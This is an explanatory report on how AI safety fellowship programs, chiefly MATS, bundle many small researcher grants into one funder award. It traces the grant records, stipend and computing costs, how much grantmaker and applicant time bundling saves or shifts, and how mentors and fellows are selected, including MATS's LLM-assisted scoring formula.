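# Fellowship and Training Programs as Aggregators of Small AI Safety Grants

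## How does one grant to a fellowship program become many researchers' stipends?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people who work on it are employed by AI companies, universities or governments. A junior researcher without such a job usually depends on philanthropic funding, which they can get in two ways.

A funder can support a researcher through an individual grant or through a place in a fellowship program. For an individual grant, the researcher applies, a grantmaker (a person who investigates proposals and recommends which ones to fund) reads the application, and the funder pays the researcher for a project or a period of work. A fellowship program is an organization that selects a group of researchers, pays them for a fixed period and usually gives them a mentor, an established researcher who supervises their work. The funder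 makes one grant to the program, which uses it to pay everyone in the group. Bundling means replacing many individual grants with one grant to a program.

A fellow is a researcher whom a program pays. The stipend covers the fellow's living expenses, and programs budget it separately from research costs such as computing. A cohort is the group of fellows in one run of a program. A stream is the set of places in a cohort that belong to one mentor or team, along with their research agenda.

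### The funders and the programs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and older grant records carry either name. It funds programs but also still funds people directly, and a newsletter from early 2026 offered scholarships and money for career transitions. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to chosen "regrantors", who spend them on projects they like. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recommends this approach for its speed and low friction.

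The largest fellowship program is MATS, which brings fellows to Berkeley and London for ten to twelve weeks of supervised research. ERA's fellowship has a larger share of governance research than MATS, and Open Philanthropy gave it $2,344,072 for its 2025 AI fellowships. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. The think tank RAND, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) and Horizon, which places fellows in the US government, offer fellowships for people who want to work on policy. In a 2024 comment on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, someone replying for MATS wrote that these policy programs and ERA already used much of the available mentoring talent in governance.

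Smaller grants work the same way. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a $500,000 grant over two years for interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The money covers the interns' stipends, software and computing. It goes to a charity that works with the center, so no intern has to apply to the funder.

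MATS has the fullest public record of any of these programs, so most of what follows is about MATS. It began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), under the name SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* records the first award, $195,000 in November 2021, for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. The same funder gave about five times as much for the second cohort in 2022, $1,008,127 according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, had 60 scholars (MATS's word for fellows at the time) and 15 mentors.

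MATS has grown quickly since then. In late 2025 it was taking 100 fellows twice a year. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest to that date. MATS then added its first autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as it moved to three cohorts a year. It counted 446 fellows over four years when it advertised the summer 2026 places, and 631 alumni by August 2026, in its call for applications to the winter 2027 cohort.

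### From the funder to the fellow

The money for the sixth and seventh cohorts, which ran in summer 2024 and winter 2024-25, is the easiest to follow.

1. Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy recommended two sets of awards. One, in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, was for $2,381,609 and went to AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit, in May 2024. The other, in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, was for $3,382,029 and went to MATS Research, the charity that runs the program, in June.
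2. An intermediary sent the cash. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a public list of its receipts, shows $3,000,000 arriving on June 11, 2024 and $382,029 on November 15, both by way of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that hosts accounts from which donors recommend gifts. The two payments add up to the June award to the dollar.
3. MATS Research spent its part on what the program supplies in kind, such as housing, offices, travel and computing. Mentors, working with MATS, decided who would get the places.
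4. AI Safety Support paid the stipends, as a separate grant to each fellow.

Each fellow still received an individual grant, but the organization that paid it had not investigated the fellow's proposal and did not need to, because the program had already selected the fellow.

The division of labor between the two nonprofits predates these cohorts. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues wrote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS did not give scholars money directly, apart from housing and office support and reimbursements for travel and computing, and that AI Safety Support offered grants to those who completed the program. In an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS told participants to regard the stipend as a private grant from AI Safety Support, "not MATS", for independent research and attendance at an educational seminar. That wording appears in a passage about tax,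 which suggests that the split served at least partly to keep the stipends legally distinct from wages. According to the same page, part-time participants got a proportional stipend, and people who failed to advance from one mentor's training phase still got $4,800 for their time.

The grant amounts fit this account reasonably well. In winter 2023-24 the stipend was $30 an hour, or $12,000 for ten full-time weeks. For 63 scholars that comes to $756,000, close to the $732,631 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support for the cohort. The summer 2023 figures match less closely. Eight weeks at $40 an hour for 60 scholars comes to $768,000, while the AI Safety Support award was $1,240,840. A paid month of training before the main program would close most of the gap.

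The recipient of MATS's own share of the budget also changed. Until 2024 the program had no charity of its own, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received and administered money on its behalf as its fiscal sponsor. BERI describes its main work as helping university research groups do things that university administration makes difficult or impossible. Once MATS Research became an independent charity, the funder could pay it directly, and BERI no longer appears in the list of new awards.

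Some of the money went through the AI company Conjecture, which received two Open Philanthropy awards for London extensions, further months of research that some fellows do after the main program. *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* was for office space and operations support, and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* was for the third cohort's stay. Other awards, from Good Ventures, each covered one kind of cost. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* paid for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* paid for one cohort's research costs.

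The table below lists the awards in order. Dates through 2024 are award dates, while 2025 dates are when MATS received the money.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | BERI | First cohort | $195,000 | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2022 | BERI | Second cohort | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2022 | Conjecture | London extension: office and operations | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
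| Nov 2022 | BERI | Third cohort | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture | Third cohort's London extension | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | BERI | Fourth cohort | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2023 | BERI | MATS program, no cohort specified | $2,641,368 | Open Philanthropy |
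| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023-24 cohort | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | Sixth and seventh cohorts | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2024 | MATS Research | Sixth and seventh cohorts | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| Oct 2024 | AI Safety Support | Extension for up to ten mentors and scholars | $709,567 | Good Ventures |
| Dec 2024 | MATS Research | Research costs, winter 2024-25 cohort | $660,000 | Good Ventures |
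| May 2025 | MATS Research | No purpose listed (two payments) | $4,558,450 | MATS |
| Jul 2025 | MATS Research | No purpose listed | $11,823,980 | MATS |
| Sep 2025 | MATS Research | No purpose listed | $3,629,280 | MATS |

The $660,000 entry may be incomplete. Open Philanthropy elsewhere mentions two grants totaling $2,321,550 for research projects in the winter 2024-25 cohort. The $660,000 is probably one of them, and the other may be among the 2025 receipts.

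### From cohort grants to general support

Nearly every award through 2024 was for a particular cohort, an extension or a research budget. Those awards totaled about $17.7 million over three years. In 2025 alone, MATS received $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in a few large payments.

The largest of these payments, the $11,823,980 that MATS received in July 2025, appears to be the first of two yearly installments. An aggregator of grant records lists a two-year award to MATS of $23,648,000, dated May 2025, and the July payment is within $20 of half that amount. This report has no page from the funder confirming the award. MATS's list for 2026 so far includes no cash gifts, only $120,000 worth of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI, so the second installment has either not arrived or not yet been added to the list.

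A general support grant lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. The two-year award may or may not carry that label, but an award that spans several cohorts works in much the same way and changes the relationship between funder and program.

Under cohort grants, the funder made a new decision every few months and could take the mentors into account. Rocket and colleagues said the number of scholars they could support depended on their funding, which depended on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors. The fourth and fifth cohorts were both smaller than the mentors wanted because money ran short. The program also had little reason to plan far ahead, and Rocket and colleagues said they would rather fund one more scholar in the next cohort than save for a later one.

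With two years of funding in hand, the program can hire permanent staff, sign leases and promise places before it knows who the mentors will be. It can also move money between stipends, housing and computing. Earlier awards partly fixed how much went to each, since the money given to AI Safety Support was for stipends and the money given to BERI or MATS Research was mostly for other things. The timing of MATS's expansion is at least consistent with longer funding making it easier to plan ahead. A few months after the large 2025 payments, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, described the program as well funded by Coefficient Giving and set out plans for a third yearly cohort and for 120 fellows in each of the other two.

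In exchange, the funder can no longer shrink the next grant if it dislikes one cohort's mentors. It has to wait for the renewal or pressure the program informally. This matters more when one funder supplies almost all the money. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures account for 96% of the cash MATS lists for 2025. The remaining $880,000 came from BERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and a handful of smaller donors.

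Small donors can still pay for an additional place, though they don't choose who fills it. In late 2024 Kidd invited donations for the next summer at $35,000 per additional scholar, and said that gifts through Manifund had already paid for about eleven.

### What a fellow receives, and what it costs

For the winter 2027 cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, MATS offers each fellow:

- a stipend of $6,400 a month;
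- a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams, or up to $16,000 a month in technical ones;
- housing, meals and travel;
- an office, a mentor and a research manager, who keeps the project on track between meetings with the mentor.

It presents all of this as a single package and no longer mentions a separate organization that pays the stipend.

Those twelve weeks are about 2.7 calendar months, which would give a technical fellow some $17,000 in stipend and at most $43,000 in computing. MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, exactly three times the monthly stipend and the lower computing rate, so it evidently counts twelve weeks as three months. On that basis, a technical fellow could receive up to $48,000 of computing, two and a half times the stipend. MATS advertises the same totals for the summer 2027 cohort, which runs from June 1 to August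 20.

Housing, meals and travel have no published price, but their cost can be roughly estimated. In late 2025, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in his part of Hixson and Kidd's *What would your organisation do with extra funding*. MATS was then about to offer its summer 2026 package, which included a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. If Kidd's figure assumed that package, with the computing budget fully spent, about $13,800 was left for everything else. The next table combines that $13,800 with the winter 2027 terms and multiplies by 120, the size of the summer 2026 cohort.

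| Item | Per fellow | 120 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 | $2.3 million |
| Computing, non-technical ceiling | $24,000 | $2.9 million |
| Computing, technical ceiling | $48,000 | $5.8 million |
| Housing, meals, travel and other added costs (estimate) | $13,800 | $1.7 million |
| Total if every fellow were non-technical | $57,000 | $6.8 million |
| Total if every fellow were technical | $81,000 | $9.7 million |

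A real cohort mixes the two kinds of stream, so its cost would fall between the totals, or below them, since many fellows will not use their whole computing budget. Donated computing also lowers the cash cost a little. Besides OpenAI's gift, MATS lists $100,000 in credits from Google in 2025 and $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024. But the cost of an *additional* fellow excludes expenses that don't depend on cohort size, such as directors' salaries, so a funder that divides its whole grant by the number of fellows will get a larger number than Kidd's.

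Stipends make up only about a quarter to a third of these totals. A funder that replaced the program with 120 individual grants of $19,200 would save a lot of money, but each researcher would have to find a desk, a mentor and a computing budget, or ask for a bigger grant.

Bundling also lets the program set how much each person gets, which a grantmaker would otherwise decide case by case. After the summer 2023 cohort, MATS surveyed alumni and found that the average respondent would have come for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS and AI Safety Support then cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, a rate that would have satisfied 85% of those alumni. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more scholars.

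Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the survey was weak evidence for how low a stipend can safely go. It reached only people who had accepted the old rate of $40 an hour, so it missed anyone who had found that too low to enroll, and respondents answered after learning what the program was worth to them. Rocket and colleagues had also heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower stipend. Whatever the reason, the cut did not last. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, and the winter 2027 stipend of $6,400 a month is $40 an hour again, at MATS's conversion of 160 hours to the month.

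The package now also covers a longer period. In winter 2023-24 it ended with the main program, and 42 scholars who wanted an extension applied separately to the LTFF, which funded 30 of them. MATS now includes extension funding in its offer to successful applicants, so the package covers what used to require a second round of individual grants.

### Programs that pay nothing, and programs that need no grant

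Some programs match junior researchers with mentors but don't pay stipends. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, for example, is part-time and remote, and gives participants a mentor and a project. A grant to SPAR pays for organizing the matches, so each place costs far less than a MATS place. The program suits students and people with jobs, who can fit the research around whatever else supports them. It does not replace an individual grant for someone who wants to do research full-time.

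The Anthropic Fellows Program, by contrast, involves no philanthropic grant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, selects the fellows and pays for their stipends and computing from its own budget. The supervision may be much the same as elsewhere, since Anthropic researchers also mentor at MATS. According to MATS, the company opens one of the largest streams there with a session in which dozens of researchers from several organizations pitch projects. But philanthropic funders have no say in how many places the Anthropic program offers or what they are for, and the company can expand or close the program as its needs change.

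## How much grantmaking time does bundling save, and who does the work instead?

A $20,000 grant to one researcher requires many of the same steps as a $2 million grant to a program. In both cases, the grantmaker has to find out who the applicant is, ask people who know their work, judge the plan and write a recommendation for a colleague to approve. Someone also has to check that the payment is legal, send it, and ask later how the work went. The larger grant takes longer, but far less than a hundred times as long. A funder that bundles goes through these steps once for a whole cohort.

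### Why small grants take so much time

According to an older Open Philanthropy account of its own process, an investigation typically took one to three months and needed two to ten hours from the applicant. A small grant, or one to a familiar organization, could take a week or less, while a large or complicated one could take six to nine months or more. The later steps shrank less for small grants. In 2023 the median wait from the start of formal approval to payment was 23 days for an individual and 25 days for a US nonprofit. Investigators also asked grantees for updates, commonly every six months, so each individual grant adds its own set of updates.

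A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) wrote that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. There can also be hidden costs, for example when the money goes to an individual, goes overseas, or comes with restrictions because the funder doesn't fully trust the recipient.

The Long-Term Future Fund ran into this problem as it grew. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. The fund made 263 grants that year, averaging about $35,000. Its managers had other jobs and generally gave it three to ten hours a week. The median response time was 29 days, but a small number of applicants waited much longer.

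Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to a new institute that the funder approved 12 days after the first conversation. The institute's founder is a Fields Medalist, which presumably made him easier to vet than most applicants, and the 12 days are elapsed time, not hours worked. Still, the grant was nearly 300 times the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, and nobody could have put 300 times as much work into it in 12 days.

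A fund that receives many applications can spend less time on each. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that Longview Philanthropy, which makes fewer and larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund, could spend more time on each one. In a comment on Bergal's post, the former fund manager Rebecca Kagan described a drawback of hurrying. She wrote that busy managers relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money.

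### The shortage of grantmakers

Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote his post to recruit more of them. He estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. When the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

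Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which had taken him 20 minutes.

Coefficient Giving has reason to emphasize its need for staff when recruiting, but it has also acted as though staff time were short. It closed a call for proposals so staff could find founders and help them start new organizations. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Even after those changes, Coefficient Giving said a lack of staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more.

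Muehlhauser's estimate suggests that small grants take a lot of grantmaker time for the money they move. In a 2,000-hour working year, $30 million comes to $15,000 an hour. A $20,000 grant that takes three hours to investigate moves less than $7,000 an hour, even without counting the time the grantmaker spends on applications that fail.

In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to spending billions of dollars well, and put more weight on noticing important considerations that others had underrated and then acting on them. If that is right, bundling helps only to the extent that grantmakers use the hours it frees for this kind of thinking. Some probably would. Muehlhauser says that creating new organizations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants, and his team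 wants to do more of it.

### A simple model

Suppose *N* researchers apply for direct grants and the funder spends an average of *h* hours on each, or *N* × *h* hours in total. If the funder pays a program instead, it spends *H* hours investigating the program and none on the applicants, which saves *N* × *h* − *H* hours.

The summer 2026 cohort of MATS gives a realistic number of applicants. The two time figures below are assumptions.

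- *N* is 2,200. The exact number was 2,203, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*
- *h* is 3 hours, averaged over quick rejections and serious investigations. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, early in its history, thought that a stranger with a demanding project needed five to ten hours beyond the reading of the application.
- *H* is 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work.

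Direct grants would take 6,600 hours and the bundle would take 100. The difference of 6,500 hours is more than three years of one person's working time.

By the same numbers, direct grantmaking would move little money per hour. If a funder had read every application and given the current MATS stipend of $19,200 to each of the 126 people MATS made offers to, it would have moved $2.4 million in 6,600 hours, or about $370 an hour. That is about one-fortieth of the $15,000 an hour that Muehlhauser's lower figure implies.

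But a funder would probably have spent less than 6,600 hours, because many of the 2,200 applicants would never have asked a funder for money. Someone who applies to MATS is asking for a mentor, an office and colleagues as well as a stipend, and may not have a project to propose without them. The Long-Term Future Fund received only 878 applications in its busy year, for everything it covered and from people at every stage of their careers. If only 500 of the MATS applicants had approached a funder, direct grants would have taken 1,500 hours.

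A funder could also screen all the applications quickly and read only the best ones closely. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 2,200 applications and five hours on each of the best 300 would take 2,050 hours. This is a third of the original figure, but still twenty times the hours needed for the bundle.

A funder that is short of staff might not do even this much. It might close its application form, as Coefficient Giving did with its call for proposals, or leave applications in a queue. In that case the bundle saves few hours that anyone would have worked, but it gets money to more than a hundred researchers whom the funder would otherwise have had no time to consider.

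### Where the work goes

Somebody still has to choose 126 people out of 2,200. With a bundle, the total work is *H* plus the hours spent by the program's staff, mentors and applicants. Direct grants also take applicants' time, so a fair comparison has to include it on both sides.

**Staff.** MATS used a large language model to screen the summer 2026 applications and score those that passed. Only 804 applicants reached the mentors' streams. Staff had to design and check this process, but they did not have to read 2,200 applications closely. A funder could do the same, so this part of the saving comes from the software and not from bundling. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team already has a tool that gathers information about a grant and drafts the write-up, including research that normally takes hours.

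Mentors in each stream reviewed the people who applied to it, and 519 applicants reached a work test, interview or similar step with at least one stream. Outside advisors also did some of the work, at least in earlier cohorts. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisors help choose the mentors and mentors choose the fellows. MATS published the description partly so that funders could rely on the process.

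Most of the people who spend these hours are working researchers who could otherwise be doing research. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should take on extra work as fund managers. But a mentor gets more out of the time than a fund manager would, because the mentor is choosing someone to work with for months and would want to talk to them anyway.

The best record of an applicant's time is a post by the pseudonymous blogger yeedrag, who logged the hours spent applying to seven programs, mostly in late 2025.

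| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Work test, no offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS (part-time research with a mentor, mostly online) | 4 | Rejected in second round |
| LASR Labs (London) | 4 | Declined final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI internship | 3 | Undecided at time of writing |

The total is 63 hours, or 61 if the two-hour coding test that MATS and Astra shared counts only once. The two programs also shared references, and yeedrag reused many of the answers from the MATS application elsewhere. Yeedrag spent 22 hours on MATS, including 19 before mentors began sending invitations, of which 13 went to questions from individual streams and six to the general application and the coding test.

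This is one person's experience of an older process. Before summer 2026, each stream at MATS reviewed its own applicants, according to MATS's analysis of fellow selection (2026). In the new process, people choose streams only after they pass the central review, so about 1,400 unsuccessful applicants didn't have to answer the stream questions. *Applying to MATS* (2026) put the first stage at one to two hours for most people. If each unsuccessful applicant would otherwise have spent five hours on the stream questions, they saved 7,000 hours in total, more than the funder saves in the worked example.

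MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied to an earlier cohort.

The table below combines these groups. The headcounts are real, but most of the hours are guesses. It assumes that a direct application takes two hours, that the first stage at MATS takes an hour and a half, and that each of the 804 people who reached the streams spends five more hours. It also assumes that mentors and their teams spend one hour on each of the 804 and two more on each of the 519, and that program staff spend 1,000 hours in all.

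| Who does the work | Direct grants | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | 6,600 | 100 |
| Program staff | 0 | 1,000 |
| Mentors and their teams | 0 | 1,800 |
| Applicants | 4,400 | 7,300 |
| Total hours | 11,000 | 10,200 |

On these guesses, bundling barely reduces the total hours. It saves the funder 6,500 hours but adds 2,800 for the program and its mentors and 2,900 for the applicants. The result also depends heavily on how long the later stages take. If they took 18 hours, as they did for yeedrag, the bundle's total would rise to about 20,700 hours, nearly twice the total for direct grants.

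That may still be a good trade, because a funder with a few dozen grantmakers and a billion dollars to spend has reason to value their hours more than an applicant's. But the applicants give up the time, and most of them get nothing for it. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* addressed the same problem for organizations. Some teams that had asked for a lot of an organization's time and then declined to make a grant would generally recommend up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each hour after that. At $250 an hour, yeedrag's 22 hours on MATS would be worth $5,500.

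Pooling applications can lower the total cost of selection as well as shift the work to someone else. At the US National Institutes of Health, the individual institutes' review branches used about half of the review staff to handle about 23% of applications, while the central office handled the rest at a much lower cost per application (NIH, 2026). Fellowship programs get this benefit within each program but lose some of it when their reviews overlap, as when seven organizations looked at yeedrag.

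### How much work is a renewal?

The worked example allows 100 hours to investigate a program from scratch, but a program with a long record might need much less. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who doubted that the field was short of grantmakers, suggested that many grants are renewals that need little review. The commenter expected a grant to MATS to mostly involve "reviewing their plans and signing off on them."

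A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that some renewals are indeed very quick, but that others are worth more time because the grantmaker can comment on a grantee's plans, encourage it to expand, help it make important hires and introduce it to useful people. The commenter meant the time it takes to decide whether to fund a grantee, while the grantmaker was also counting the time spent helping the grantee improve. A funder could renew a grant without giving that help, though it might end up with a worse program.

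Open Philanthropy's older account falls somewhere between them. When a grant ended, the funder investigated again in much the same way, with more attention to progress, and this was sometimes faster and simpler. Neither side of the exchange gave a number of hours. For a program as large as MATS, the number hardly matters, because the funder in the original example would still save more than 6,000 hours even if the renewal took 500.

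How often the funder renews matters more. The funder made at least fourteen separate awards for MATS between November 2021 and December 2024. At 100 hours each, they would have taken 1,400 hours, though grantmakers probably reviewed some of them together. A two-year award covering five cohorts would take 20 hours per cohort if it also required 100 hours.

Renewals can also be delayed. Another commenter, who sometimes serves as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why MATS and similar organizations could still use millions more if Coefficient Giving had money it could not spend. Muehlhauser would not discuss particular organizations, but he gave several general reasons. Some organizations want a wider range of funders. Some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some have found new uses for money since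 their last grant, but the staff cannot investigate such claims every few months. Others are waiting for a renewal. Such a delay is worse for a program than for an individual because it can hold up a whole cohort's stipends.

### When the saving disappears

At three hours per applicant, a 100-hour investigation of a program saves the funder time if at least 34 of the program's applicants would otherwise have applied to the funder. A large program easily saves time. A new program with a dozen places and few applicants may not, especially if the funder has to help set it up. If only 20 of its applicants would otherwise have applied, the funder would spend 100 hours on the program to avoid 60 hours of reviewing applications.

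Bundling saves less time if rejected applicants then apply to the funder directly. MATS rejected or waitlisted about 2,070 people in summer 2026. If a tenth of them asked the funder for individual grants, the funder would spend about 620 more hours reviewing applications. If all of them did, bundling would save the funder less than 300 hours in total, because it would still have to review nearly all the applicants.

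The same thing happens when a bundle covers only part of what fellows need. The Long-Term Future Fund received 42 extension applications from MATS scholars in winter 2023-24. At three hours each, these would have taken 126 hours, more than the time budgeted in the example for investigating the entire program.

A funder that supports many programs also has to investigate each of them, even when they attract the same people. Investigating seven programs at 100 hours each takes 700 hours. If those programs drew on a shared pool of 200 people who would otherwise have applied for grants, the funder could have read every application in 600 hours.

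Finally, AI tools could make direct grants faster to assess. If they cut the average from three hours to 15 minutes, 2,200 applications would take 550 hours. The same tools would presumably also shorten the investigation of a program, so bundling would save a few hundred hours instead of several thousand. The funder would still have to pay and track 126 grants separately, and faster assessment would not provide the researchers with mentors.

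## Who chooses the researchers once the funder has paid the program?

A funder that pays a fellowship program decides whether the program runs and roughly how large it can be, but not who gets a place. At MATS, mentors rather than staff mostly made that choice until 2026, so bundling did not simply replace the funder's judgment with the staff's. Staff chose a panel of advisors, the advisors rated prospective mentors, and the mentors picked the fellows. Staff now do more to select both mentors and fellows, but a fellow still needs a mentor who wants them. All 126 offers for summer 2026 went to people whom at least one stream had ranked.

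### How MATS chooses mentors

More people want to mentor at MATS than the program can support. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to take 80. *MATS mentor selection* describes how staff chose among the applicants. The staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. Those 12 worked at research nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmaking organizations and the safety teams of AI companies.

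Most advisors rated only the applicants whose field they knew. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, the minimum and ideal number of scholars, their confidence in the score, and any conflict of interest. The median applicant got scores from four advisors. MATS based its decisions mostly on the average score, taking confidence and conflicts into account. It generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because staff thought the panel might be biased.

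Staff had more discretion than these cut-offs suggest. They decided which of the people who scored between 5 and 7 would add variety, and in neglected fields they paid special attention to advisors who specialized in those fields. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, so one person's opinion could count for a lot there. Staff also accepted a late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. When some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS had offered them, staff gave the places to other mentors. In the end, MATS accepted 38 mentors and 77 scholars.

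MATS expected to use nearly the same process for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor. The best evidence of its current process is its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (September 2026). Advisors still rate mentors, alongside a standing selection committee. But the new program manager will "own" the process, which includes recruiting mentors, weighing the ratings against data from past cohorts, and proposing how many fellows each mentor and research agenda should get. MATS's leadership approves the proposal. The advertisement gives no numerical cut-off, so it is unclear whether the 7-out-of-10 rule still applies.

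The job is close to grantmaking, as MATS itself says. The person who takes it will have to decide, for example, whether the next few places should go to agent foundations or to AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. MATS now supports about 300 fellows a year, and their stipends alone would come to $5.8 million at the winter 2027 rate. When a funder bundles small grants through MATS, someone still has to compare research agendas. Some of that work moves to MATS, where one person will do it three or four times a year with advice from a committee.

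### From separate streams to a central review

Mentors had nearly full control over which fellows MATS selected through the eighth cohort. MATS added a partial central review for the ninth cohort and a full one for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

The older process varied a lot between mentors. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 describes filling in a short general form and then, weeks later, answering separate written questions for each mentor. A mentor commented that their stream worked very differently, with a demanding work task and no interviews.

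Most of what outsiders know about the new process comes from MATS's analysis of fellow selection, a set of 31 short studies dated May 10, 2026 and meant to help plan the autumn cohort. It has no named author, and its mentions of a "CLAUDE.md" file and "project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent did much of the work. The counts are probably more reliable than the commentary, which does not always match them. In one place the commentary states that the bottom three-fifths of applicants in the largest track "essentially never" reached the mentors, but the rates in the table above that statement are 16%, 30% and 31%.

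Applicants for summer 2026 went through three stages.

1. They described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks, which are broad research areas. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems and attracted 1,683 of the applicants, the grades went into one composite score. MATS counts 1,187 people who got no further than this stage, more than at any other.
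3. The survivors applied to particular streams, which ranked the people they wanted, often after interviews or work tests. Streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

MATS gives inconsistent figures for how many people reached the third stage. Its outline of the process lists "~600" advancing on their scores, its count of each stage lists 804, and two of the other studies list 1,059 people applying to streams. People who advanced by other routes account for some of the gap.

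### Scoring an applicant

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance measures how well the applicant's research experience fits the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one. The composite runs from 0 to 4, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* The weights add up to one, so the individual grades presumably also run from 0 to 4.

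Suppose an applicant has written two good papers in a field related to AI safety, has worked for years as a software engineer, and has trained only a few models.

| Skill | Grade | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills (adjacent field) | 3 | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 | 1.275 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 0.35 × 0.50 × 2 | 0.350 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 0.35 × 0.30 × 4 | 0.420 |
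| Mathematics | 3 | 0.35 × 0.20 × 3 | 0.210 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 0.15 × 3 | 0.450 |
| Composite | | | 2.705 |

This applicant would probably have gone through to the streams. In MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46, compared with 1.78 for those who failed the central review.

If the same two papers were in a distant field, the research line would fall to 0.900 and the composite to 2.33, slightly below the average for people who got through. Even a perfect grade in machine-learning engineering would add only 0.35, not quite enough to make up the difference. The relevance rule therefore matters a good deal to someone changing fields. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* explains that MATS chose all the weights by judgment and did not fit them to data. Somebody on the staff had to decide how much to discount work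 in a distant field, which is a separate question from whether the weights pick out better researchers.

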